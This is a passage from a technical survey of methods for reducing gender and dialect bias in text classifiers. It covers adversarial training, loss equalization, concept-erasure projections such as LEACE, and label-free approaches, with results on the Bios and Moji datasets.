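Counterfactual augmentation uses a list of paired words, such as "he" and "she". Researchers copy each training text, swap the paired words in the copy, keep the class label and train on both versions. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) gives the example of pairing "he is a doctor" with "she is a doctor". The method has no standard strength setting, although one could vary the strength by augmenting only some of the texts.

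After this treatment, Bios would have 17,658 surgeon biographies for training, half of them with "she", but 85% of that half would describe men's careers. The method removes the link between pronouns and occupations without teaching the classifier much about how female surgeons' biographies differ from male ones. This may be why it reduced the RMS gap only slightly in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

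Swapping is also useful as a test. *FairNVT* (2026), a method that injects noise into representations, compares the classifier's confidence on 100 biographies before and after the swap. A classifier could pass this test and still rely on gendered words that were not swapped.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also needs group labels. The encoder *h* turns a text into a representation, from which the classifier *c* predicts the class and a second network, the adversary, predicts the group. Elazar and Goldberg train them with opposing goals. With a strength setting λ added, these are:

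- the adversary minimizes *L*(adv(*h*(*x*)), *z*)
- the encoder and classifier minimize *L*(*c*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) − λ × *L*(adv(*h*(*x*)), *z*)

where *L* is the loss. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary fails.

In practice, researchers train the encoder, classifier and adversary together, with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. Training normally works backwards from the loss to calculate gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the loss. The reversal layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the way back. If increasing a number in the representation would help the adversary, the encoder learns to decrease it. Researchers discard the adversary after training.

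An encoder can retain group information even when the adversary fails to detect it. On balanced sentiment data, Elazar and Goldberg's adversary finished training with 49.0% accuracy at predicting dialect, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh network with the same architecture on the same data, and it identified the dialect 56.0% of the time. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. One likely reason is that the encoder kept changing while the original adversary trained, whereas it stayed fixed for the fresh network.

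Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder did not fully hide dialect even in the tweets it was trained on, since newly trained networks could still recover it from them. This was partly because of rare words. Tweets whose dialect was consistently recoverable contained less frequent words, which probably received too few updates for the encoder to neutralize them.

Making the adversary stronger helped only sometimes. With λ = 5, the sentiment classifier's accuracy never got above 50%. Using five adversaries with different random starting weights reduced leakage from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the main task could not be trained. On data with a skewed mix, five adversaries reduced leakage from 73.5% without an adversary to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy also fell, from 79.5% to 71.5%.

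Later researchers used diverse adversaries (DADV) or gave the adversary the true class (A-ADV). Giving it the class should help on Bios, where most nurses are women, so a representation that reveals "nurse" also reveals a lot about gender. An ordinary adversary penalizes the encoder for this, even though the classifier needs the information. An adversary given the occupation can improve its predictions only by using gender differences within that occupation, which are the differences that matter for equal opportunity.

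The results do not clearly support this reasoning. In Shen and colleagues' *fairlib* experiments, the method that combines both ideas had the smallest gap of the three adversarial methods on Moji (9.1 points, compared with 9.6 for DADV). On Bios it had the largest (11.0, compared with 9.4 for DADV and 9.3 for a single ordinary adversary).

Adversarial training can reduce the gap without removing much group information. In the Moji results that Leteno and colleagues compiled in 2025, DADV reduced the gap from the baseline's 38.8 points to 9.6, but lowered leakage only from 87.9% to 78.8%. A contrastive method, which pulls together representations of the same class and pushes apart those of the same group, did the opposite on Bios. It lowered leakage from 98.0% to 76.3%, but its gap was slightly larger than the baseline's.

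### Equalizing the loss

FairBatch acts on the gap more directly. It repeatedly checks the partly trained classifier and adjusts how often it samples each combination of class and group. If the classifier recognizes too few female surgeons, the next batches contain more of them. The strength setting is the size of each adjustment. Unlike fixed balancing, FairBatch responds to the classifier's errors during training. However, Shen and colleagues found that it could not produce a decent classifier from 1,000 or fewer Moji tweets.

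Their own two methods add a penalty to the average loss *L*:

EO-CLA: *L* + λ Σ |*L*(*c*, *g*) − *L*(*c*)|

EO-GLB: *L* + λ Σ |*L*(*c*, *g*) − *L*|

Here *L*(*c*) is the average loss for a class, *L*(*c*, *g*) is the average loss for one group in that class, and the sums run over all classes and groups. EO-CLA penalizes differences between groups within a class. EO-GLB also penalizes differences between classes, which helps with rare occupations. On Bios, the two methods had nearly the same RMS gap, but EO-GLB had a macro-averaged F1 of 75.1, compared with 72.1 for EO-CLA.

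Shen and colleagues argue that the penalty tracks the TPR gap because the average of −log *p* over the texts of a class approximates −log TPR. Equal losses should then mean roughly equal true positive rates. But the approximation can fail badly. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 for every text from one group. It classifies all of them correctly, with an average loss of 0.67. For another group, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for 80% of the texts and 0.3 for the rest. It classifies only 80% of these correctly, yet the average loss is 0.28. The penalty would push training to help the first group, which already has the higher true positive rate.

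With two groups, EO-CLA amounts to reweighting. The loss for a combination ordinarily has a weight equal to its share *s* of the batch. The penalty changes this weight to *s* + λ for the group with the higher loss and *s* − λ for the other. On Moji with λ = 0.05, the weight of a combination with a 10% share would rise to 0.15 or fall to 0.05. If λ is larger than *s*, then *s* − λ is negative, and training pushes the classifier to do worse on the group with the lower loss. This could happen even with a small λ on Bios, where many combinations make up far less than 1% of the data.

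An ablation by Shen and colleagues fits this explanation. They split EO-CLA into one version that only raises the weight of the worse-served group and another that only lowers the weight of the better-served group:

| Version of EO-CLA on Bios | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 81.5 | 72.1 | 12.8 |
| Only raises weights | 80.0 | 72.1 | 9.0 |
| Only lowers weights | 76.7 | 53.2 | 19.2 |

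Lowering weights seriously hurt performance, particularly on rare occupations, and left a larger gap than the baseline's 16.7. On Moji, where no combination is rare, using both changes gave the smallest gap.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average:

minimize max over *g* of *L*(*g*)

Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.2 for a group with 90% of the texts and 0.9 for a group with the other 10%, an average of 0.27. Changing the losses to 0.3 and 0.5 would raise the average to 0.32, so ordinary training, which minimizes average loss, would not favour the change. Group DRO would, because it minimizes the worst group's loss, which falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Its objective doesn't reward equal losses, so raising the better-served group's loss doesn't help unless it lowers the worst loss. But if one group's texts are harder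 to classify, or mislabelled, training may concentrate on them and increase the other groups' losses.

Gandhi and colleagues describe several variants of group DRO. One averages the *k* largest losses in each batch, where *k* controls the method's strength, and needs no group labels. Another finds the *k* largest losses within each group and trains on the worst group. They applied these methods to predicting masked words, so their results are weak evidence of how group DRO would perform on biographies or tweets.

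### Wasserstein independence

Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*, train a classifier whose internal representation is unrelated to that of a network trained to predict the group. Their method, WFC, works as follows:

1. A frozen encoder turns each text into a representation.
2. A small network, which they call the "demonic" model, learns to predict the group from it and is then frozen too.
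3. A second small network learns the actual task.
4. A third network, the critic, scores pairs of internal representations, one from each of the other two. Some pairs come from the same text, and others are shuffled at random.
5. Training minimizes the classification loss plus β times the difference between the average scores of the real and the shuffled pairs.

If the two representations are independent, shuffling makes no difference and the penalty is zero. When the critic's scores are limited in how sharply they can change, the largest possible difference equals the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

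The strength setting β has different effects on the two datasets. In their 2025 extension, Leteno and colleagues found that raising β from 1 to 100 on Moji reduced the equal-opportunity gap from 8.6 to 5.3 points but lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 67.9%. On Bios, the same change reduced gender leakage from 96.7% to 77.7%, but the gap grew slightly, from 11.0 to 12.1 points.

WFC is also sensitive to design choices. When the researchers replaced the demonic model's internal representation with its predicted group, the gap on Moji rose from 8.6 to 35.0 points, almost as large as with no debiasing. They could not explain why fairness fell so much.

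An advantage of WFC is that only the demonic model needs group labels. On Bios, this model needed only 1% of the training set to predict gender with 99% accuracy. The labels can also come from another dataset. After training on 8,640 artificial sentences from a sentiment dataset, the demonic model predicted gender in Bios with 98.1% accuracy, and the final gap was almost unchanged at 11.1 points. When the researchers removed gendered words from a different source dataset, accuracy averaged only 75.3% and the gap was 13.2 points. Adding an extra term that aligned the two datasets' representations raised accuracy to 98.0% and reduced the gap to 11.3 points.

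The 2025 paper also proves that the dependence between predictions and true groups exceeds the dependence between predictions and predicted groups by at most an amount proportional to the demonic model's error rate. The bound is loose: on Moji, where the demonic model is right 88.5% of the time, it allows an excess of 46% of the largest possible dependence. The method did much better on Moji than the bound guarantees.

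### Training without group labels

Some methods use no group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a classifier, gives more weight to the texts it got wrong, and trains again. BLIND, by Orgad and Belinkov, trains a second model to predict whether the classifier will classify a text correctly. When that prediction is accurate, BLIND gives the text less weight, on the theory that the classifier is relying on a shortcut.

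Neither method distinguishes errors related to gender or dialect from other errors. JTT also needs enough errors to learn from. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, left JTT out of a test on toxic comments because BERT misclassified only about 3% of them.

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024) proposed DAFair in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*. It targets a particular attribute using pairs of prototype texts, such as "This biography is about a man" and "This biography is about a woman". During training, it measures how similar each biography's representation is to the two prototypes, converts the similarities into probabilities and penalizes any departure from 50:50. For example, similarities of 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, with a penalty of 0.11. The total loss is the classification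 loss plus λ times the sum of the penalties over several pairs. Iskander and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten pairs for each task and drew four at random at each training step.

Iskander and colleagues chose λ without group labels. Following a rule from BLIND, they used the most extreme setting that kept at least 97% of the original accuracy. This setting may not be the fairest.

DAFair reduced the gap more than JTT or BLIND on both occupations and Twitter sentiment, though the reductions were modest. On occupations, the gap fell from 14.7 to 12.3 points and accuracy fell from 83.4% to 82.3%. On sentiment, the gap fell from 25.3 to 21.7 points. DAFair also did better than methods that remove group information from the representation when those methods had at most 100 labelled tweets or 1,000 labelled biographies. It did worse when they had 1,000 labelled tweets or 100,000 labelled biographies.

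*Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does not require naming the protected attribute. It calculates the average representation of each class and penalizes each text's distance from that average. If all nurses had the same representation, that representation could not contain information about an individual nurse's gender, age or anything else. Because a rare class may have few texts in any one batch, each average also includes some of the average from earlier batches. A further term requires the classifier to recognize the class averages. Without these two additions, accuracy on Bios dropped from 84.0% to 80.2%.

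On Bios, with explicit gender words removed, the method lowered the accuracy of a network trained to recover gender from 67.0% to 59.2%, where chance is 50%. That was slightly better than adversarial training, which used gender labels and reached 60.8% at best with the same encoder. Classification accuracy fell only from 84.3% to 84.0%. Masoudian and colleagues did not report TPR gaps, so it is unclear whether the classifier treats men and women more equally. On hate speech in tweets, the accuracy of recovering the dialect fell from 93.3% to 66.7%. They did not test the method on sentiment.

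The idea has an inherent limit when class and group are related. Even if every biography had the average representation for its occupation, guessing "female" for every nurse would still be right 91% of the time.

### Published results on Bios and Moji

The table lists accuracy in percent and TPR gaps in percentage points. Except for the rows from Leteno and colleagues, the results date from 2022 to 2024 and are mainly of historical interest.

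| Method | Experiment by | Moji accuracy | Moji gap | Bios accuracy | Bios gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undebiased baseline | Shen and colleagues, *fairlib* | 72.3 | 38.8 | 82.3 | 14.9 |
| Balancing within classes | same | 75.4 | 12.3 | 83.8 | 9.5 |
| One adversary | same | 75.6 | 10.7 | 81.7 | 9.3 |
| Diverse adversaries | same | 75.6 | 9.6 | 81.9 | 9.4 |
| Diverse, class-conditional adversaries | same | 75.0 | 9.1 | 81.9 | 11.0 |
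| FairBatch | same | 75.1 | 9.5 | 82.2 | 10.5 |
| EO-CLA | same | 75.3 | 10.8 | 81.8 | 11.1 |
| Undebiased baseline | Iskander and colleagues | 79.2 | 25.3 | 83.4 | 14.7 |
| JTT | same | 78.1 | 23.7 | 81.3 | 14.2 |
| BLIND | same | 76.5 | 22.7 | 82.5 | 13.8 |
| DAFair | same | 77.2 | 21.7 | 82.3 | 12.3 |
| DAFair, rerun | Leteno and colleagues, 2025 | 79.5 | 26.9 | 83.7 | 13.6 |
| WFC | same | 75.2 | 8.6 | 82.4 | 11.0 |
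| Undebiased baseline, Mistral encoder | same | – | – | 85.5 | 13.9 |
| One-stage adversarial training, Mistral encoder | same | – | – | 84.8 | 9.7 |
| Adversarial training with balancing, Mistral encoder | same | – | – | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| WFC, Mistral encoder | same | – | – | 85.2 | 10.0 |

Rows from different experiments are only roughly comparable. Iskander and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, adjusting the encoder itself, and drew their own sample of 100,000 tweets from the same source as Moji. The WFC experiments used frozen encoders, with DeepMoji for the tweets. The 2023 WFC paper describes the *fairlib* setup as a frozen BERT, but the 2025 one labels most of the same debiased results as fine-tuned.

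In *fairlib*, balancing appears to improve accuracy on Bios from 82.3% to 83.8%, but fine-tuning could account for the gain if only the debiased models had fine-tuned encoders. Iskander and colleagues' fine-tuned baseline reached 83.4% without any debiasing. In *Balancing out Bias*, which used a frozen encoder, accuracy fell to 79.4% with balancing.

The methods that use group labels for training differ little. On Moji, the six in *fairlib* are within 1 point of each other in accuracy and about 3 points in the gap. Having group labels at all appears to matter more than the choice among these methods. JTT, BLIND and DAFair, which don't use them, all left gaps above 20 points on the tweets, although Iskander and colleagues started from a smaller gap of 25.3 points.

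The newest full set of results comes from the 2025 paper's experiment with an encoder built on Mistral, a large language model. The better encoder raised the baseline's accuracy on Bios by about 3 points but reduced its gap by only 1, so debiasing was still needed. Adversarial training with balancing had a smaller gap than WFC but was less accurate. Leteno and colleagues rank it above WFC because its distance to the optimum is 1.7, compared with 2.7 for WFC. They define the optimum as the best accuracy and fairness that any of their models achieved. If the optimum is instead perfect accuracy and fairness, the two methods tie at 17.9. The gated model with balancing did better than both, with 84.4% accuracy and a gap of 7.3 points, but it needs the subject's gender at prediction time.

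Papers from 2026 also use other measures, which makes this ranking harder to extend. *FairNVT* reports state-of-the-art demographic parity on Bios with a frozen BERT, but demographic parity is a poor criterion for Bios. *KINDER* (2026), which tests on Bios and Moji, reports the worst class's TPR gap alongside the RMS gap. It chooses settings by validation performance alone, which can favor weakly debiased models.

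## Methods that remove group information from the representation

Adversarial training is meant to keep group information out of a representation while the encoder is learning, whereas removal methods start from a trained encoder. Researchers compute a representation for every training text, find an edit that makes the group harder to recover, and train a new prediction layer on the edited representations. They apply the same edit to the representation of each new text, usually without knowing the text's group. This takes little compute and works even when they can't retrain the encoder.

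Researchers usually judge the result by leakage, which is how accurately a classifier, called a probe, can predict the group from the representation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), a probe predicted gender from ordinary BERT representations of Bios biographies with 99.4% accuracy.

### Removing one direction by hand

BERT represents a text with 768 numbers, but two are enough to show how removal works. Suppose four biographies have these representations:

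| | Original | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | (4, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Woman B | (0, 4) | (−2, 2) |
| Man A | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Man B | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The two numbers add up to 4 for both women and −4 for both men. A linear probe, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, therefore identifies gender perfectly with the weights *w* = (1, 1). To remove this direction, we subtract the part of each representation that lies along it:

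*x*′ = *x* − [(*w* · *x*) / (*w* · *w*)] × *w*

For Woman A, *w* · *x* is 4 and *w* · *w* is 2, so *x*′ = (4, 0) − 2 × (1, 1) = (2, −2). After the edit, all four sums are zero, and the average representation is (0, 0) for both women and men.

### INLP, SAL and LEACE

INLP (iterative nullspace projection) finds the directions by training probes:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group from the representation.
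2. Remove the direction of its weights, as above.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations, and repeat until it does little better than chance.

One round of removal is rarely enough, because other directions that correlate with the group usually remain. Each round also deletes any other information in the removed direction, including information about the task.

SAL (spectral attribute removal) calculates the directions without training any probes. It starts from the cross-covariance between representation and group,

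Ω = (1/*n*) Σ *x*ᵢ *z*ᵢᵀ

where *z*ᵢ encodes the group of text *i* as numbers. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, then orders the directions in the representation by how strongly they vary with the group, and SAL removes the first *k*. If we code women as 1 and men as −1 in the example, Ω is (2, 2), which is the same direction as before. An attribute with only two groups leaves SAL very few directions to find.

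LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves for the smallest edit. Among all linear edits that bring the covariance between representation and group to zero, it picks the one that moves the representations least, measured by the average squared distance. For two groups, the formula is

*x*′ = *x* − *s* × [*s*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*s*ᵀΣ⁻¹*s*]

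where *s* is the covariance between representation and group, Σ the covariance matrix of the representations and *μ* their mean. The vector *s* points from one group's average to the other's. The fraction is a linear estimate of which group the text belongs to, so LEACE shifts each text along that line in proportion to how strongly it resembles one group. In the example, this gives the same result as INLP and SAL. In real data, where the numbers in a representation correlate with each other, the three methods generally differ.

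LEACE gives every group the same average representation in the data used to calculate the edit. On that data, no linear classifier can therefore predict the group with a lower average loss than a classifier that ignores the text. This holds for any convex loss, including the log loss commonly used in training.

The guarantee does not cover accuracy. Suppose one number in the representation is 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%, and −1 for 90% of men and 9 for the other 10%. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would change nothing. But a rule that labels positive numbers "woman" and negative numbers "man" would be right 90% of the time.

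### What linear removal leaves behind

In the example, the edited representations still reveal gender. The first number is 2 or −2 for the women and 1 or −1 for the men, so a probe that uses its absolute value always identifies gender correctly. Removal made the two groups' averages equal but left the women's values more spread out. A linear probe cannot use this difference, but a neural network or an occupation classifier with more than one layer can.

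Kernel versions of these methods expand the representation into many nonlinear features and remove directions there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against probes that are linear in those particular features.

To stop every possible probe, an edit has to give the groups the same distribution, not just the same average. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, still uses a projection, but chooses it to make the distributions as similar as possible. It measures their difference with the maximum mean discrepancy:

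MMD² = average *k*(woman, woman) + average *k*(man, man) − 2 × average *k*(woman, man)

where *k* is a similarity score that is high for nearby points. With the right choice of *k*, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. The strength setting is the number of dimensions to keep. Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results by applying LEACE first, because minimizing this discrepancy does not explicitly make the averages equal.

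Using a projection to match distributions can remove much of the representation. In our example, only one direction is left after LEACE, and gender can still be predicted from it. LEOPARD would have to delete that direction too, so none of the representation would remain.

A nonlinear edit can do better. For example, we could replace each original pair with 1 if its first number is larger than its second, and with −1 otherwise. Woman A and Man A both become 1 and the other two people become −1, so gender can't be inferred from the new number. Someone who also knew the gender could still recover the original pair exactly, because (4, 0) is the only woman's pair that becomes 1.

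Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a pair of networks to find edits like this. An encoder *e* turns the representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder *d* tries to rebuild the representation from the code and the group label. They minimize

average ‖*x* − *d*(*e*(*x*), *z*)‖² + λ × HSIC(*e*(*x*), *z*)

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures any form of dependence, including nonlinear. The decoder receives the group as a separate input, so the code does not need to contain it. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together would remove all group information and keep everything else. The proof assumes that everything else is unrelated to the group, which is false for Bios because occupation and gender are strongly related.

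Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, also minimizes HSIC, but does so in rounds. Each round trains a small encoder to reduce dependence on the group, then rearranges the encoder's output so that useful information is easier to keep in the next round. Obliviator can use the occupation labels to select which information to keep. MUtE (Saillenfest, 2026) predicts each text's group and then reshapes both groups' distributions toward the same bell curve. If the prediction is wrong, the text gets the other group's transformation.

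### How much information remains

Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator on Bios, using four frozen encoders. The figures are approximate percentages, and the ranges for Obliviator cover versions with and without occupation labels. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time.

| Encoder | Gender leakage | Occupation accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
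|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

Simai and colleagues trained each probe, a network with five hidden layers, three times and used the most accurate run. But they also trained each removal model five times and reported the run with the best trade-off between occupation accuracy and leakage, so typical results would be somewhat worse. The lead over Obliviator on BERT is at least 13 points, which is probably too large to be explained by choosing the best run.

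A leakage figure is a lower limit, because a better probe might find more. In one of Akbari and colleagues' tests, neural network probes did no better than chance, while a support vector machine, another type of classifier, recovered the attribute about 80% of the time. The networks had trained poorly, and they did about as well as the support vector machine after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions. Akbari and colleagues therefore report the strongest result from ten probes. Simai and colleagues' result with BERT held for three more types of probe, which recovered gender 54.3% to 56.8% of the time.

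Saillenfest and Lemberger used DeepMoji representations of tweets from DIAL, with equal numbers of tweets in each dialect. Applying LEOPARD after LEACE lowered dialect leakage from 88.0% to 57.2% and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older nonlinear methods, FaRM (from *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*) and its kernel version, KRaM, did better on both measures, with 53.7% leakage and 73.9% accuracy.

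Simai and colleagues used BERT and a different version of DIAL, in which 63.1% of the tweets are in standard English. Their leakage of 62.4% to 64.1%, depending on the probe, is therefore close to chance, although it looks worse than LEOPARD's. Sentiment accuracy was between 62.1% and 67.2%. They also tested statistically for remaining dependence between code and dialect, and found none in any of the 20 samples of 1,000 tweets but some in 10 of 20 samples of 5,000, so a slight dependence remains.

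### Profiles instead of group labels

All these methods need group labels to calculate the edit. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, replace the labels with what authors write about themselves. Their method, H-SAL, is SAL with one change: instead of the group *z*ᵢ, the cross-covariance uses a representation *h*ᵢ of the author's profile text:

Ω = (1/*n*) Σ *x*ᵢ *h*ᵢᵀ

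H-SAL then removes the directions in which a text's representation varies most closely with its author's profile. A profile might mention a home town, a degree or a job title, so a single edit can cover several attributes. A profile also gives H-SAL many more directions to remove than a two-group label would. The profiles are necessary only for calculating the edit, not for classifying new texts.

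The method depends on the profile and the text sharing the same group information. Shao and colleagues point out that a text can covary with both the profile and the group even when the profile and group are unrelated, in which case the method would remove the wrong information. In their data, probes predicted an author's gender from the profile 62% to 75% of the time, depending on the encoder and community.

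Shao and colleagues built a benchmark from four Stack Exchange communities, where users answer each other's questions: Stack Overflow (programming), Mathematics, Super User (computers) and English. The task is to predict whether an answer is helpful, meaning that its score from other users reaches a threshold of 2, or 3 in English. The benchmark has five attributes:

- clusters of similar display names
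- gender, guessed from the display name
- country, limited to the five most common in each community
- reputation, the site's score for a user's past contributions
- engagement, based on how active the user has been

They split the answers 60/10/30 into training, validation and test sets, with no author in more than one set. Without this rule, a classifier could learn to recognize prolific authors rather than helpful answers. The test set therefore contains new authors from communities already seen in training.

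The researchers removed 50 directions with H-SAL and trained a logistic regression on frozen representations from BERT, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. As a control, they also removed 50 random directions. Their published TPR gaps are averages over the three encoders, and the table averages these across the four communities. All figures are in percentage points.

| Attribute | No removal | Random directions | SAL, with group labels | H-SAL, with profiles |
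|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Gender | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Country | 9.6 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Reputation | 9.8 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Engagement | 8.6 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

H-SAL had a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 combinations of attribute and community and tied in two, but it was less accurate than SAL in all 20. On average, H-SAL lowered accuracy by about 1.8 points and SAL by 0.6. SAL removed far fewer directions, so part of H-SAL's advantage may come from stronger removal rather than from better information about the authors.

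The gender results provide little evidence for or against H-SAL. It reduced the gap by 1.2 points, but Super User's test set has only 188 entries for each gender, so chance alone could easily move the gap by several points. The classifiers were also weak on the gender data, with accuracy between 54% and 59% before removal, when guessing would give 50%.

### Selective debiasing

Editing every representation lowers accuracy even on texts that the classifier was handling well. Kuzmin and colleagues, whose FF-score appeared earlier, edit only some of them. For each new text, they calculate the class probabilities twice, from the original representation and from a version edited with LEACE. They then use KL divergence to measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ. If the difference is large, group information probably strongly influenced the original prediction, so they use the edited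 version. Otherwise they keep the original.

For example, if removing gender lowered the probability of "nurse" from 90% to 40%, the method would use the edited prediction. It would keep the original if the probability fell only to 88%. The strength setting is the share of predictions to replace, from none (the original classifier) to all (ordinary LEACE). Kuzmin and colleagues found that this method narrowed the performance gap between methods that edit a finished model and methods that change the training. It cannot detect bias that LEACE fails to remove, because both predictions would share that bias.

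### Does lower leakage mean fairer predictions?

Completely removing group information from a representation guarantees demographic parity, but not equal opportunity. If a representation is completely independent of gender, for example, any classifier that uses only that representation predicts each occupation equally often for men and women.

Suppose 20 of 100 women are surgeons and 80 are nurses, while 80 of 100 men are surgeons and 20 are nurses. A perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 100% in every group. But its predictions leak information about gender, because guessing "man" for each predicted surgeon and "woman" for each predicted nurse is right 80% of the time.

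Suppose a removal method makes the predictions independent of gender, so the classifier labels 50 women and 50 men as surgeons. In the best case, the 50 women are the 20 female surgeons and 30 nurses, and the 50 men are all surgeons.

| | Perfect classifier | After removing gender |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from predictions | 80% | 50% |
| Female surgeons recognized | 100% | 100% |
| Male surgeons recognized | 100% | 62.5% |
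| Female nurses recognized | 100% | 62.5% |
| Male nurses recognized | 100% | 100% |

Leakage has fallen to chance, but the TPR gap has grown from zero to 37.5 points in both occupations. The same conflict exists in Bios, though it is less extreme. Given the 23% difference between men's and women's occupations calculated earlier, someone who knew only a person's true occupation could guess their gender correctly 61.5% of the time in a sample with equal numbers of men and women. Any representation that fully preserves occupation must therefore leak gender at least that much.

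A classifier can also have equal true positive rates for men and women when its representation fully reveals gender. The representation might contain gender as a separate number to which the prediction layer gives no weight. Independence between the representation and gender within each class would guarantee equal opportunity, for example if nobody could tell female surgeons from male surgeons by their representations. Leakage measured over all biographies at once mixes the harmful leakage within occupations with the leakage that comes from knowing the occupation.

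In Saillenfest and Lemberger's results on Bios, leakage and fairness are only loosely connected. They trained neural networks on frozen BERT representations, both as probes and as occupation classifiers. The last column gives the accuracy of the crude check described earlier (random "professor" answers) at the same RMS gap.

| Method | Gender leakage | Occupation accuracy | RMS gap | Accuracy of crude check |
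|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4 | 79.5 | 15.6 | 79.5 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | 7.3 | 53 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | 6.5 | 51 |
| LEOPARD, keeping 10 dimensions | 58.8 | 53.4 | 6.6 | 51 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, keeping 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 56 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, keeping 250 | – | 70.1 | 10.6 | 64 |

Of the four strongest edits, the one with the lowest leakage has the largest gap. At the same gap, it is also less accurate than a crude baseline that answers "professor" at random, and the other three are only slightly more accurate than that baseline. Most of the four edits' apparent gain in fairness could therefore come from recognizing fewer people of either gender. The milder edit that keeps 250 dimensions clearly beats the baseline.

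MUtE's results also show that less leakage does not always mean a smaller gap. Saillenfest found that MUtE reduced leakage to about chance, lower than FaRM or KRaM, but its gap on Bios was 9.1 points, compared with 8.2 for FaRM and 5.6 for KRaM. MUtE is still the most useful of the three because it was far more accurate, at 70.2% compared with 55.4% for FaRM and 51.2% for KRaM. But if the aim is equal opportunity, the downsampling result from *Balancing out Bias* is better, with a gap similar to MUtE's and accuracy about 9 points higher, and downsampling removes nothing from the representation.

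Saillenfest also used MUtE to reduce the gap without removing gender. He trained the occupation classifier on 50,000 unedited representations plus 50,000 copies that MUtE had moved to the other gender. At test time, the classifier received unedited representations, with all their gender information. The gap fell from 17.1 to 10.5 points, while accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%.

On tweets, removal helps up to a point. Akbari and colleagues applied Obliviator to DeepMoji representations of DIAL tweets with the same skewed mix as Moji:

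| Dialect leakage | Sentiment accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.4 | 38.2 |
| 75 | 70.4 | 23.5 |
| 65 | 64.1 | 9.2 |
| 55 | 57.8 | 9.2 |

Reducing leakage from 65% to 55% lowered accuracy by another 6 points and did not narrow the gap. Someone who tuned the method by leakage alone would choose the last row.

Removing gender from the text itself can still be the best option when balancing is impossible. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on Bios biographies from five medical occupations. In one experiment, they trained it only on biographies of female nurses and psychologists and male surgeons, dentists and physicians. They tested five methods: repeating biographies from the smaller group, group DRO, two penalties on overconfident predictions, and replacing names, pronouns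 and titles with neutral ones.

All five methods narrowed the overall performance gap between men and women. But all except neutral wording had an F1 score of 0 for male nurses and only 15 to 49 for female surgeons. Neutral wording scored above 60 for both. Repeating biographies could not help with male nurses, because the training data contained none. Brandl and colleagues conclude from all their experiments, which also covered human rights cases, that reducing bias inside a model and equalizing its performance across groups are independent.

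Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *How Far Can It Go?* that the encoder debiasing methods they tested often reduced the gender bias detected by particular measures but left much of the gender information in the representation. No method used alone consistently made the resulting text classifiers fairer.

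## Debiasing large language models that classify by prompt

A large language model can classify texts without training on the task. The user writes a prompt with an instruction, the list of classes and the text, and takes the model's answer as the prediction. The prompt may include a few solved examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot).

### From a prompt to a class

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers turn these probabilities into a class in different ways. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, each of the 16 models receives a biography and the 28 occupation names, and can only produce tokens that spell one of those names. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) asks the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every occupation. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* offers only two occupations, the true one and a fixed alternative, and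 picks the name to which the model assigns the higher probability. Random guessing is right 3.6% of the time with 28 options and 50% of the time with two, so accuracies from these designs are not comparable.

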